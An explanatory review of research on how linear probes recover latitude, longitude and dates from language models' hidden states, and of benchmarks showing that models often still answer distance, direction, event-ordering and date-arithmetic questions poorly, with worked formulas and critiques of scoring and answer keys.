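# The gap between decodable coordinates and dates and language models' spatial and temporal reasoning

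## What a probe reads and what a question about place or time demands

A large language model is a neural network that learns from enormous quantities of text to produce text piece by piece, at each step estimating which piece is likely to come next. Since 2023, researchers have shown that a very simple statistical tool can recover where a place lies, or when a person died, from the numbers such a network computes while processing the name. Yet models of the same kind have often done poorly on questions that need these quantities, such as which of two cities is further north, how far apart they are, or what date falls 90 days after another. "The gap" refers to good decoding of a quantity combined with poor answers to questions that require it.

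A probe takes in one name and returns one value. To answer a question about the distance between two cities, the model usually has to work the distance out, because for most pairs no text has ever stated it.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. The vector for a token at a given layer is that token's hidden state. Within each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at the last token of a name can reflect the whole name. Names of places and people depend heavily on this. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that 97% of such names in a large collection span more than one token, with a median of three.

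A linear probe is a linear regression from hidden states to some known quantity. To build one for geography, a researcher runs thousands of place names through the model, saves the hidden state at the last token of each name at one chosen layer, and stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix H. A second matrix Y holds the true latitudes and longitudes. Ordinary regression looks for the weights W that bring HW as close as possible to Y. With thousands of weights to set, such a fit easily latches on to accidents of the sample, so the usual choice is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights:

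Ŵ = argmin_W ( ‖Y − HW‖² + α‖W‖² ) = (HᵀH + αI)⁻¹ HᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the penalty; α = 0 gives ordinary regression. For a new name with hidden state h, the probe predicts hŴ, a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with one set of weights for latitude and another for longitude. The probe is deliberately simple because a more flexible one might compute the answer itself from indirect clues in h. Success with a weighted sum suggests that h already contained the value in a form that needed little further computation.

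A good fit to the names in the sample proves little, so researchers score the probe on names that it has not met. If it does well there, the quantity is decodable. The usual score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a probe can also do worse than that and score below 0. It helps to turn the formula round. The typical (root-mean-square) error equals the standard deviation of the true values times √(1 − R²). An R² of 0.91 therefore leaves a typical error of about 30% of the standard deviation, which is a lot of ground when the places lie all over the world.

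A second score, Spearman's rank correlation, compares only the order of the predictions with the true order, so a probe can score well even if all its predictions are on the wrong scale.

### What probes have recovered

Before 2023, the evidence suggested that language models encoded little geography. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed five models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. Their best linear probe missed by 3,077 km on average, and the probe for GPT-2 missed by 4,498 km. Shuffling the coordinates among the cities raised the error to around 7,000 km, so the hidden states did contain some geographic information. But Word2Vec, an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector, had an error of 3,447 km, lower than most of the newer models. Liétard and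 colleagues called the geographic knowledge "limited". In hindsight, their more revealing finding was that the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) probed three sizes of Llama-2, a model family from Meta, and six sizes of Pythia, a family of smaller research models. The largest model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), about two hundred times as many as the largest in the 2021 study. Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six datasets of places and dated items. The places range from the Caspian Sea to the Borden Avenue Bridge in New York City. The dated items are historical figures such as Cleopatra and Carl Sagan; songs, films and books with their creators; and *New York Times* headlines. To exclude names the models were unlikely to have seen in training, they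 dropped world places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years and kept only the 350 most famous historical figures who died in each decade.

The table gives R² on unseen items for hidden states 60% of the way up the layers. The nonlinear probe in the last column is a small neural network with 256 units.

| Dataset | Names | Quantity | Llama-2-7b, linear | Llama-2-70b, linear | Llama-2-70b, nonlinear |
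|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | release date, 1950 to 2020 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
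| Headlines | 28,389 | publication date, 2010 to 2020 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Across all three Llama-2 sizes, nonlinear probes never scored more than 0.02 higher than linear ones, and on several datasets they scored lower. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. They also rose with model size and were much higher for Llama-2 than for Pythia, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to Llama-2's larger training text (2 trillion tokens against 300 billion). Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name barely changed the scores, so the model seems to compute the location whether or not the text calls for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by more than the researchers had expected.

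They also reported proximity error, a measure of their own. For Rome, it is the share of places whose decoded positions are closer to the real Rome than Rome's own decoded position is. The measure reflects that a 500 km miss matters more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. Against a chance level of 0.5, Llama-2-70b scored 0.071 on world places and 0.262 in New York City.

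A probe with an R² of 0.9 can still make large errors. Barenholtz refitted the probes for Llama-2-7b, matched the published R² values to within 0.01, and then calculated the errors in ordinary units. Half the predictions for places were off by more than 758 km. For year of death, the median error was 95 years on a timeline of nearly 2,800 years. Zero is also too low a baseline for judging R², because fixed word vectors, averaged over the words in a name, already reach 0.50 to 0.59 on the world coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds that the spelling of names accounts for half to two-thirds of the R² for world and US places. The probes still recover 63 to 77% of what spelling leaves unexplained, so the main result for those places stands. The New York result does not stand, because spelling alone scores 0.33 there and Llama-2-70b's 0.359 is within the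 margin of error of that figure. The New York numbers therefore give no real support to Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of single cities.

Why should a model that learns from text hold a latitude in a form that a weighted sum can extract? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical account. Suppose that how often two place names turn up near each other in text depends, apart from how common each name is, only on the distance between the places:

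P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned from such statistics vary in waves along the underlying map or timeline. The strongest components are the slowest waves, which separate one end of the map from the other, and the faster, weaker ones add detail. A linear probe can approximate the coordinate by adding up these waves. With r components, the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r for a timeline and as 1/√r for a map, so a few components give a rough position but a precise one takes many more. Months form a circle, since December is next to January. The proofs concern simple word vectors, though the team found much the same shapes inside large language models.

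In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) worked without a fitted regression. They used output embeddings, the single vectors that commercial models return for a whole text. They subtracted the vectors of a few early State of the Union speeches from those of a few late ones to get a direction in the vector space, then ranked the speeches from 1988 to 2019 along it. With three pairs of example speeches, the better of two models reached a Kendall's τ of 0.79. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about 90% of the pairs were in the right order. The same method applied to place names gave correlations of 0.796 with true latitude and 0.941 with true longitude. On a separate collection of news articles, the method ordered dates that lay between its examples but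 failed on dates beyond them. Feuerstein and colleagues suspect that it follows changes in news topics rather than time itself.

Decoding a place or date from a model's activations with a probe does not show that the model uses that value when it answers a question. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged this. To reduce this doubt, they tested probes on whole countries and decades left out of the fitting and looked for single neurons that track place or date. They left open how a model might get from a stored position to an answer about two places, and that step involves more than the word "map" suggests.

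### What has to happen between the value and the answer

A recall question asks for a stored value, such as the latitude of Rome or the year Dante died. A relational question asks for something like a distance, a direction or an order, which can only be worked out from two or more values. The probe results bear most directly on recall.

To answer a relational question, the model needs a value for each of the two names, and these values sit in hidden states at different tokens. It has to bring them together where the answer begins, do the right calculation, and turn the result into a word or a number. If it answers directly, without written steps, all of this must happen inside its layers. A probe's high R² is evidence only about whether the model has a value for each name.

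The easiest cases are deciding which of two events came first or which of two places is further north, because they only require subtracting one value from the other and checking the sign. Rome lies at 41.90° N and New York at 40.71° N, a difference of +1.19°, so Rome is further north. Dante died in 1321 and Marco Polo in 1324, a difference of −3 years, so Dante died first. An error that shifts both values by the same amount cancels out, but other errors can reverse the answer when the values are close. The difference in latitude here is about 132 km on the ground, and three years is a small gap on a timeline of three millennia.

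East and west are more complicated because longitude wraps around. Tokyo is at 139.7° E and San Francisco at 122.4° W. Plain subtraction puts them 262° apart, but the shorter way, across the Pacific, is 98°. A linear probe places longitude on a straight line that breaks at 180°, so any calculation from its output has to account for the wraparound.

**Distance.** The shortest route over a sphere is an arc of a great circle, and the standard way to find its length is the haversine formula. With φ for latitude, λ for longitude, Δ for the difference between the two places and R for the Earth's mean radius of 6,371 km, Movable Type, a website of navigation formulas, gives it in this form:

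a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2)

d = 2R · atan2(√a, √(1 − a))

The function atan2(y, x) returns the angle whose tangent is y/x, in the correct quadrant. New York's longitude is 74.01° W and Rome's is 12.50° E, so Δλ is 86.51°. The difference in latitude, Δφ, is 1.19°. Then a = 0.0001 + 0.758 × 0.744 × 0.470, or about 0.265. This corresponds to an angle of 62.0° at the centre of the Earth, so the distance is 6,891 km. Treating the Earth as a perfect sphere usually introduces an error of less than 0.3%.

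The cosines are needed because meridians converge towards the poles. One degree of longitude is 111 km at the equator and 56 km at 60° N, so a distance, unlike the north-south comparison, depends on the actual latitudes as well as the difference between them. A cruder method treats the region as flat, multiplies the longitude difference by the cosine of the average latitude, and applies Pythagoras's theorem. It is very accurate over short distances, but for New York and Rome it gives 7,227 km, which is 5% too long. A model could use a shortcut like this on many questions, and an observer could not identify its method from a few wrong answers.

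**Direction.** The compass bearing at the start of the great-circle route, measured clockwise from north, is

θ = atan2( sin Δλ · cos φ₂ , cos φ₁ · sin φ₂ − sin φ₁ · cos φ₂ · cos Δλ )

The initial great-circle bearing from New York to Rome is atan2(0.743, 0.477), or 57.3°, well north of east. On a flat map, Rome appears almost due east because the two cities' latitudes hardly differ. The bearing also changes along the way. In Movable Type's example of a trip between two points on the 35th parallel, near Baghdad and Osaka, the heading starts at 60° and ends at 120°. A question about direction therefore has to specify which bearing counts as correct, and an answer based on a flat map is not foolish.

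**Date arithmetic** means adding days to a calendar date, subtracting them, or finding the interval between two dates. To find the date 90 days after 15 January 2024, one counts 16 days to the end of January, 29 in February and 31 in March, which leaves 14, so the answer is 14 April. In 2023, when February had 28 days, it would have been 15 April. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years not divisible by 400. The same calculation therefore gives 15 April in 1900 and 14 April in 2000. Intervals also require counting the days in each month. The 328 days from the fall of the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989 to German reunification on 3 October 1990 consist of the 21 days left in November, 304 days in the ten full months from December to September, and three days in October.

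Software usually avoids this by converting each date to a running count of days. The complete years before year y contribute

365(y − 1) + ⌊(y − 1)/4⌋ − ⌊(y − 1)/100⌋ + ⌊(y − 1)/400⌋

days, where the brackets mean rounding down. After the conversion only plain addition or subtraction remains. The date probes in the table aim at something similar, a single number on a timeline, but with nothing like the resolution of a day: an R² of 0.746 on headlines leaves a typical error of about half the standard deviation of dates that span a decade. Date arithmetic also differs from the geographic cases in that the question normally states the starting date. The model has no birth or death year to recall, only the rules of the calendar, so a wrong answer here points to the calculation or to those rules. When the question names two events and leaves their dates out, it has to recall the dates as well.

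Test answers are often words rather than numbers, so someone has to decide which values each word covers. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) builds questions about local districts in England from computed bearings and distances. A bearing from 45° up to 135° counts as east, and the other three directions get 90° each. Under this rule the bearing from New York to Rome is east, but with eight compass points it would be north-east. Two districts are "close" if they lie within 47.76 km of each other, the average distance in the dataset, and "far" otherwise. A model could know the distance between two districts to the kilometre and still be marked wrong on "close" or "far", unless the question includes the cutoff.

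## How well models judge distance and direction

If a question gives the coordinates of two places, the model only has to calculate the distance or direction between them. If it names one place and asks for the coordinates, the model only has to recall them. If it names two places and asks how far apart they are or which direction one is from the other, the model has to do both. Comparing results on these three kinds of question gives some idea of where models go wrong, although the scoring makes the comparison less reliable than it appears from the published numbers.

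### Coordinates printed in the question

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) contains 57,800 questions generated from GeoNames, a public database of places. They are divided into 17 tasks of 3,400 questions each, in two tracks. The nine "Pure GPS" tasks need only mathematics, such as calculating the distance and bearing between two coordinates, finding the point partway along a route, calculating the area of a polygon, or converting between coordinate formats. The eight "Applied" tasks also need knowledge of the world, such as naming the city at a coordinate, giving the direction from one named city to another, picking the nearest of four cities, or spotting the city that lies far from the rest. Truong and colleagues held out 30% of the questions for testing and gave them, without tools, to 14 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Mistral, all available by January 2026.

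On distance, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 99.9. This looks like the share of questions it got right, but it is one minus the mean percentage error:

score = 1 − (1/n) Σ |d̂ᵢ − dᵢ| / dᵢ

where dᵢ is a true distance and d̂ᵢ the model's answer. A score of 99.9 therefore means that the answers were off by 0.1% on average. One sample question pairs Djenné in Mali with Parbhani in India, 8,610.5 km apart, and there 0.1% is about 9 km. That is excellent, but the scale is forgiving lower down. The flat-map shortcut that makes New York to Rome 5% too long would earn 95 on that question. The smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, scored 68.2, so its answers were wrong by nearly a third on average.

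Other tasks were marked much more strictly. For the point partway along a route, an answer had to be within 0.01° of the truth, and the 14 models averaged only 16.1. GPT-4.1 failed a question about the midpoint between a district of Chicago and a town in Venezuela because its answer was about 8 km off. The route is over 4,200 km long, so an 8 km error on a question about its length would have scored 99.8. Much of the apparent difference in difficulty between the two tasks may therefore come from the marking. The polygon area results are better evidence of a real weakness. Nine of the 14 models scored zero, and for a polygon of 371,518 km², GPT-4.1 named the right formula but answered 2,200,000.

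The instructions also let models show their calculations before answering, although Truong and colleagues set the models' built-in reasoning to low or switched it off where they could. A model that writes out the haversine formula line by line can keep each intermediate result in the text. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9, so it can do the calculation under these conditions, but the score is not evidence that it could give the distance directly, with the whole calculation done inside its layers.

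Small models can fail even when they have nothing left to calculate. Radouane and colleagues asked models questions about English districts that depended on a cutoff between "close" and "far". In one version, the prompt included the coordinates, distances, bearings and cutoff, so the model only had to compare numbers. The best accuracy they report is 66.7%, for Qwen3-8B on distance questions with three options, where guessing gives 33%. For models of this size, some of the errors come from the last step, turning a number into the right word.

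### Coordinates recalled from a name

Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, had models complete sentences such as "The geo-coordinates of Kathmandu are" for 3,527 cities, the same number that Liétard and colleagues used for their 2021 probes. LLaMA-13B, from the generation before Llama-2, answered for 89% of the cities and missed by 864 km on average. When the sentence used "latitude and longitude" instead, the average error fell to 386 km, but the model answered for only 31% of the cities, presumably those it could locate most accurately. Both errors are less than half the lowest error from the 2021 probes. OPT-13B, a model of the same size, missed by at least 2,450 km and answered for fewer than a quarter of the cities.

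Models can recall the location of a famous landmark precisely. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St Anne's Column in Innsbruck. The typical error was 268 m for GPT-4o and 317 m for Gemini. Both models tended to place the column too far north, and Abbasi and colleagues suspect that better-known sights on that side, such as the Golden Roof, biased the estimates towards them. This is one monument in a much-visited city, so the result is a poor guide to accuracy for ordinary towns. In the reverse task, where the models had to name the Austrian state for each of 840 grid points, they were right for 81% and 86% of the points.

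Truong and colleagues tested models on less famous places. They gave each model a place name and one of its two coordinates and asked for the other, accepting errors up to 0.1°, which is 11 km in latitude. The models averaged 8.3% correct, and the best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, got 12.4%. The test is harsh, partly because it includes obscure namesakes. One sample question pairs "San Diego" with a latitude of 10.33°, which rules out the Californian city. The models did about as badly when given coordinates and asked for the city, averaging 7.3%, but they averaged about 81% for the country. Given the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, the capital of neighbouring Ondo State. The scoring gave no credit for naming an adjacent town, even where the two towns have grown together.

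Shifting the coordinates at random, typically by up to 1 km, made little difference to the models' accuracy. Truong and colleagues conclude that the models have a general sense of geography instead of a memorised list of coordinates. They may be right, but this test is weak evidence, because a 1 km shift hardly ever moves a point into another country or province, and accuracy at city level was already low.

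Models' recall of locations seems accurate to the right country and often to the right part of it, and is much more precise for famous places. That should be enough to work out the direction from Paris to Tokyo, but not the direction between two neighbouring towns.

### Relations between named places

One GPSBench task asks for the direction from one named city to another, such as Mikkeli to Sosnovka, with north, south, east and west as the options. The two cities are always on the same continent and between 200 and 3,000 km apart. Random guessing would score 25%.

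The table compares this task with tasks that supply coordinates. It also includes finding the nearest city and naming a city from its coordinates. The distance column gives percentage error. For bearings, Truong and colleagues describe a margin of 5°. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Distance, coordinates given | Bearing, coordinates given | Direction, coordinates given | Direction, names only | Nearest city | City at a coordinate |
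|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 70.7 | 58.5 | 73.3 | 2.5 or 12.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99.9 | 99.2 | 69.7 | 62.2 | 86.4 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.9 | 99.8 | 46.6 | 56.6 | 89.6 | 2.5 or 12.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.5 | 83.0 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 70.9 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 | 64.8 | 84.4 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97.8 | 90.5 | 64.1 | 42.5 | 24.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 97.6 | 84.5 | 58.1 | 51.7 | 71.3 | 3.6 |
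| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 96.3 | 72.7 | 70.8 | 87.2 | 80.5 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.8 | 90.9 | 51.0 | 53.1 | 82.4 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-Large | 87.2 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 47.5 | 81.8 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 80.4 | 67.3 | 65.5 | 52.6 | 33.1 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 75.3 | 47.1 | 38.6 | 44.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.5 | 52.3 | 35.8 | 38.2 | 18.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.2 | 45.1 | 32.4 | 35.1 | 12.4 | 1.0 |
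| Mean | 90.6 | 77.6 | 53.6 | 51.8 | 59.3 | 7.3 |

(Truong and colleagues' tables disagree about which of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini scored 2.5 on the last task and which scored 12.9.)

GPT-5.1 calculates bearings almost perfectly when given coordinates, but picks the right direction only 58.5% of the time when given place names alone. Its errors with names therefore probably come from recalling the coordinates too imprecisely or answering without using them, rather than from the formula. Qwen3-8B also has trouble with the calculation itself, scoring only 45.1 on bearings even with coordinates.

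This contrast would be cleaner if the direction tasks were sound, and there is reason to doubt it. GPT-5-mini scores 99.8 when it has to state a bearing and 46.6 when it has to turn the same kind of coordinates into one of four directions. A model that can work out a bearing of 80° should not then struggle to choose "east". A sample question suggests what has gone wrong. It asks for the direction from a point at 0.06° N, 34.29° E to a point at 40.25° N, 8.39° W, roughly from Lake Victoria to Portugal. The initial great-circle bearing is

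θ = atan2(−0.517, 0.645) = −38.7°, or 321.3°

which is closer to north than to west. The official answer is west. There is something to be said for west, since the points differ by 42.7° in longitude and 40.2° in latitude, but a model that calculates the bearing correctly and picks the nearest direction gets no credit. Truong and colleagues sort bearings into eight compass directions, while the question offers four, so a north-westerly bearing has no obvious home. The same difficulty may well affect the questions with names only. Scores of around 50 on these two tasks reflect the answer key as well as the models.

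The nearest-city task does not settle the matter either. Several models do well on it, but its sample prompt prints coordinates beside the names, so they may be calculating the answer from those. Mistral-Small's score of 0.6 is so far below the 25 expected from guessing that its cause is probably unrelated to geography.

Models did not judge directions best in the regions where they knew cities' positions best. They named the city at a given coordinate 14.7% of the time in North America, 8.3% in Eastern Europe and 2.6% in South Asia. On directions between named cities, they scored 48.1 for North America, 59.7 for Eastern Europe and 56.5 for South Asia. One would expect the two rankings to match if models found directions by recalling positions, but the doubts about the answer key apply here too, so the pattern deserves little weight on its own.

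Truong and colleagues conclude that models are generally more reliable at real-world geography than at geometry, since scores across all tasks averaged 67.7 on the Applied track and 57.8 on the Pure GPS track. These averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Models scored 99.5 on telling apart cities that share a name, which raises the Applied average, and 11.0 on polygon area, which lowers the Pure GPS average. But they were better at working out bearings from coordinates (77.6) than directions between named cities (51.8). After Truong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on 34,680 of the benchmark's questions, its score for spotting the outlying city rose from 8.1 to 64.6, but its score for directions between named cities fell from 42.5 to 22.9, slightly below guessing.

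Even old models do better at estimating distances between well-known cities. Bhandari and colleagues had LLaMA-13B state the distance in kilometres between pairs of 93 US cities, and its answers correlated at 0.92 with the true distances. They then tried to rebuild the map from these answers using multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that the gaps between them match a table of distances as closely as possible. They rotated, stretched and shifted the arrangement to fit the known positions of all but one city, then read off the position of the remaining city.

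When the cities were arranged on a flat map using the model's stated distances, the average error was 347 km. True distances gave an error of 190 km, partly because no flat map can match distances on a globe, and random distances gave 1,440 km. Counts of how often two cities appear in the same sentence gave 1,237 km, so the model's distances reflect geography much better than those counts do. It is unclear how much of this the model worked out rather than recalled, since some text may well state the distance between two large American cities.

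### Borders that mislead

People make a characteristic mistake about directions. In an experiment that Stevens and Coupe published in 1978, people in San Diego, California, had to draw the direction to Reno, Nevada, on a circle with north at the top. Most of them pointed north-east. San Diego lies at 32.72° N, 117.16° W and Reno at 39.53° N, 119.81° W, so Reno is 6.81° further north and 2.65° further west. The bearing is

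θ = atan2(−0.0357, 0.1190) = −16.7°, or 343.3°

which is west of north. Stevens and Coupe argued that people do not store the position of every city. They remember how the states lie and infer the cities from that. Nevada is mostly east of California, so Reno "must" be east of San Diego.

Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make the same mistake. They wrote 14 questions, mostly about American cities. In seven, the positions of the states, countries or continents suggest the wrong answer. They asked for only the direction, so the models had to answer directly. They asked each of three models every question ten times.

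| Model | Correct, misleading questions | Correct, other questions | Correct, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11 of 70 (15.7%) | 60 of 70 (85.7%) | 71 of 140 (50.7%) |
| GPT-4 | 23 of 70 (32.9%) | 60 of 70 (85.7%) | 83 of 140 (59.3%) |
| Llama-2-70b | 5 of 70 (7.1%) | 62 of 70 (88.6%) | 67 of 140 (47.9%) |

(The published overall figures are 47.3%, 55.3% and 44.7%, which match the same counts divided by 150 instead of 140.)

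The drop is large, but three of the seven misleading questions have disputable answers. All three models scored zero on the direction from Rome to Philadelphia. The official answer is south-west, and they usually answered north-west. Philadelphia is slightly further south than Rome, but the great-circle route from Rome starts at a bearing of 301°, which is north-west. The same objection applies to Monaco and Chicago, and to Portland and Toronto. Without these three questions, GPT-3.5 has 11 correct answers out of 40, GPT-4 has 23 and Llama-2 has 5. The bias remains, though for GPT-4 the evidence now comes from only two questions. GPT-4 was almost always wrong about San Diego to Reno and Tijuana to San Antonio, but right every time about Wilmington to Philadelphia and Memphis to Milwaukee.

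Gurnee and Tegmark's probes recovered the positions of US places from Llama-2-70b with an R² of 0.864, yet the same model placed Reno east of San Diego ten times out of ten. However, Reno is only about 240 km further west than San Diego, a small distance compared with the probes' errors.

Fulman and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the bias from text written by people who share it, or from simplified descriptions of geography. They report that the models could recall accurate coordinates when asked but did not seem to use them. For example, GPT-4 gave the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto but still got the direction wrong. This example is one of the disputed three, however, so it is not good evidence that the model failed to use what it knew.

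Truong and colleagues later tested GPT-4.1 on 22 questions of this kind. Adding the coordinates to the questions raised its score from 9 to 14. On the ten questions where state or country locations are misleading, its score rose from 7 to 10, which suggests that GPT-4.1 could work out the answers but either lacked the coordinates or did not use them unprompted. On eight others it scored zero both times. Truong and colleagues attribute these failures to deeper limits in spatial reasoning. But GPT-4.1 scored 97.5 on bearings from printed coordinates, and an error in the answer key would explain the eight failures at least as well.

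### A stated distance that made answers worse

Museum records of plants and animals often describe a place by its distance and direction from another, such as "30 miles S of Auckland City". Converting this to coordinates is easy on paper. Auckland's latitude is about 36.85° S, and thirty miles is 48 km, or 0.43° of latitude, so the place is at about 37.28° S. A model has to retrieve Auckland's coordinates from its name and then calculate the new position.

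Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025), in *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models*, tested whether models use the distance stated in a description. They deleted the distance from 59 New Zealand descriptions, leaving, for example, "S of Auckland City". If the models had been using the distance, their answers should have got worse. GPT-4o's answers improved, and those of a small Mistral model the researchers had trained on thousands of New Zealand records got only slightly worse.

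GPT-4o's attempts to apply the offset most likely did more harm than ignoring it would have. Most offsets in such records are short, so giving the coordinates of the named place works fairly well, and a poor calculation can easily do worse. The test used only 59 descriptions, so the result is only suggestive. The task as a whole was still hard for a newer model, GPT-5. In a larger test on 500 New Zealand descriptions, it placed at most 59.4% of them within 10 km of the true spot, compared with 71% for the specially trained Mistral model, which has only 7 billion parameters.

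### The models of 2026

*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, on questions about 201 countries and territories. Answering from memory, the best of the nine models scored 22.7%, below the 28.8% that one would get by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The models averaged 33.0% on direction questions, although most of these have only two or three possible answers.

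The test lowers these scores by asking about many obscure places ("How far is Mbélé from Bilsem?") and counting refusals as wrong answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B came last with 12.4%, but it answered only 24% of the questions and got about half of those right. Its refusals are little evidence of poor spatial reasoning. *GeoBenchLLM* (2026) reports better results for the same model, which did well on a broad set of geographic tasks. Models of 8 billion parameters or fewer came close to it only with their reasoning mode switched on.

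When Böckling and colleagues supplied the relevant facts and let the models run code, the average score on direction questions rose to 85%. Like the GPSBench results, this suggests that models judge direction well when they have coordinates. Because the models received the facts and the ability to run code together, the score does not show which helped more. The models still did poorly on other kinds of question, averaging 26% on shapes and 11% on converting places into global grid codes, and no model scored above 68% overall. Böckling and colleagues conclude that computation is the bottleneck. This is fair for the benchmark as a whole, but the tasks that lower the scores have little to do with judging which of two cities is further north.

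The strongest model Böckling and colleagues tried, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, correctly answered 73.4% of a selection of 109 questions when given the relevant facts. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52.9% on the same questions, or 64.2% with more room to reason. Models of this class have little trouble with general spatial logic. On the 80 questions in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 93.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.8%. In the 2026 results, models still struggle to recall little-known places and to carry out long geometric calculations. Böckling and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.1 from memory, so its score doesn't show how well it judges a direction from two place names alone.

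## How well models order events and calculate with dates

Ordering two events mainly tests whether a model can recall and use their dates, while date arithmetic tests whether it can count. Models have made mistakes on the two tasks for different reasons.

### Dating one event and ordering two

Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, tested six models on dating and ordering events. The events, from between 1750 and 2023, came from Wikipedia's pages on individual years, excluding any whose description mentioned a year. In the dating test, the models received one event, such as the death of former Pope Benedict XVI at the age of 95, and had to give the year, the month or the full date. In the ordering test, they received two events and had to answer "True" or "False" to "Did A happen before B?" The two events were either from the same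 year or a fixed number of years apart. Each test used about 3,000 events or pairs.

The table gives the percentage of events each model dated correctly, then the percentage of pairs it ordered correctly at each separation. Guessing would get about half the pairs right. A dagger marks a figure that appears at more than one separation for the same model.

| Model | Right year | Right day | Same year | 1 year apart | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
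|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 | 13.0 | 49.9 | 51.6† | 50.8 | 51.6† | 51.0 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.5 | 32.9 | 36.3 | 49.4† | 36.8 | 49.4† | 42.1 | 49.4† |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 62.9 | 24.6 | 48.4 | 81.1† | 57.5 | 81.1† | 74.4 | 81.1† |
| Jamba 1.5 | 75.4 | 36.0 | 49.0 | 49.5† | 50.2 | 49.5† | 51.5 | 49.5† |
| Command R+ | 75.5 | 38.7 | 52.8 | 50.6 | 54.4 | 57.8 | 64.1 | 70.4 |
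| GPT-4 | 77.0 | 56.3 | 53.5 | 56.9 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 79.4 | 86.6 |

Every model named the right year for more than half the events, and GPT-4 named the right day for 56.3%. These answers are much more precise than anything the linear probes recovered, although the models and items differ. In Barenholtz's refit for Llama-2-7b, the median error for year of death was 95 years, while Llama 3.1, a later model of similar size, gave the exact year 52.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 tended to place events too late, and its worst answer was off by more than 300 years.

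The dating scores depend somewhat on how the models wrote their answers, because a program extracted the dates from the text and had to handle at least 20 formats. Qwen 2.5 and Jamba 1.5 scored higher on the full date than on the month and year alone (36.0% against 30.9% for Jamba). A model that knows the full date should also know the month and year, so the program may have misread some of the shorter answers.

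GPT-4's ordering improved steadily with separation, from 53.5% for events in the same year to 86.6% for events a century apart. Llama 3.1 stayed at about 50% throughout. The dating scores give a standard for judging these figures. Suppose a model dates a share p of events to the right year. It recalls both years, compares them, and tosses a coin whenever either is wrong. If its success on one event is independent of its success on the other, then for events at least a year apart it will order this share of pairs correctly:

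p² + (1 − p²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2

That comes to 80% for GPT-4, 79% for Command R+ and 64% for Llama 3.1. GPT-4 fell well short of its figure at 1, 5 and 10 years, and the other two never reached theirs. The coin-toss assumption is also pessimistic, because a slightly wrong year still gives the right order when the events are decades apart. So the models could state the dates but made poor use of them when ordering events directly. This resembles the gap between probes and answers, except that here both measurements come from the models' answers.

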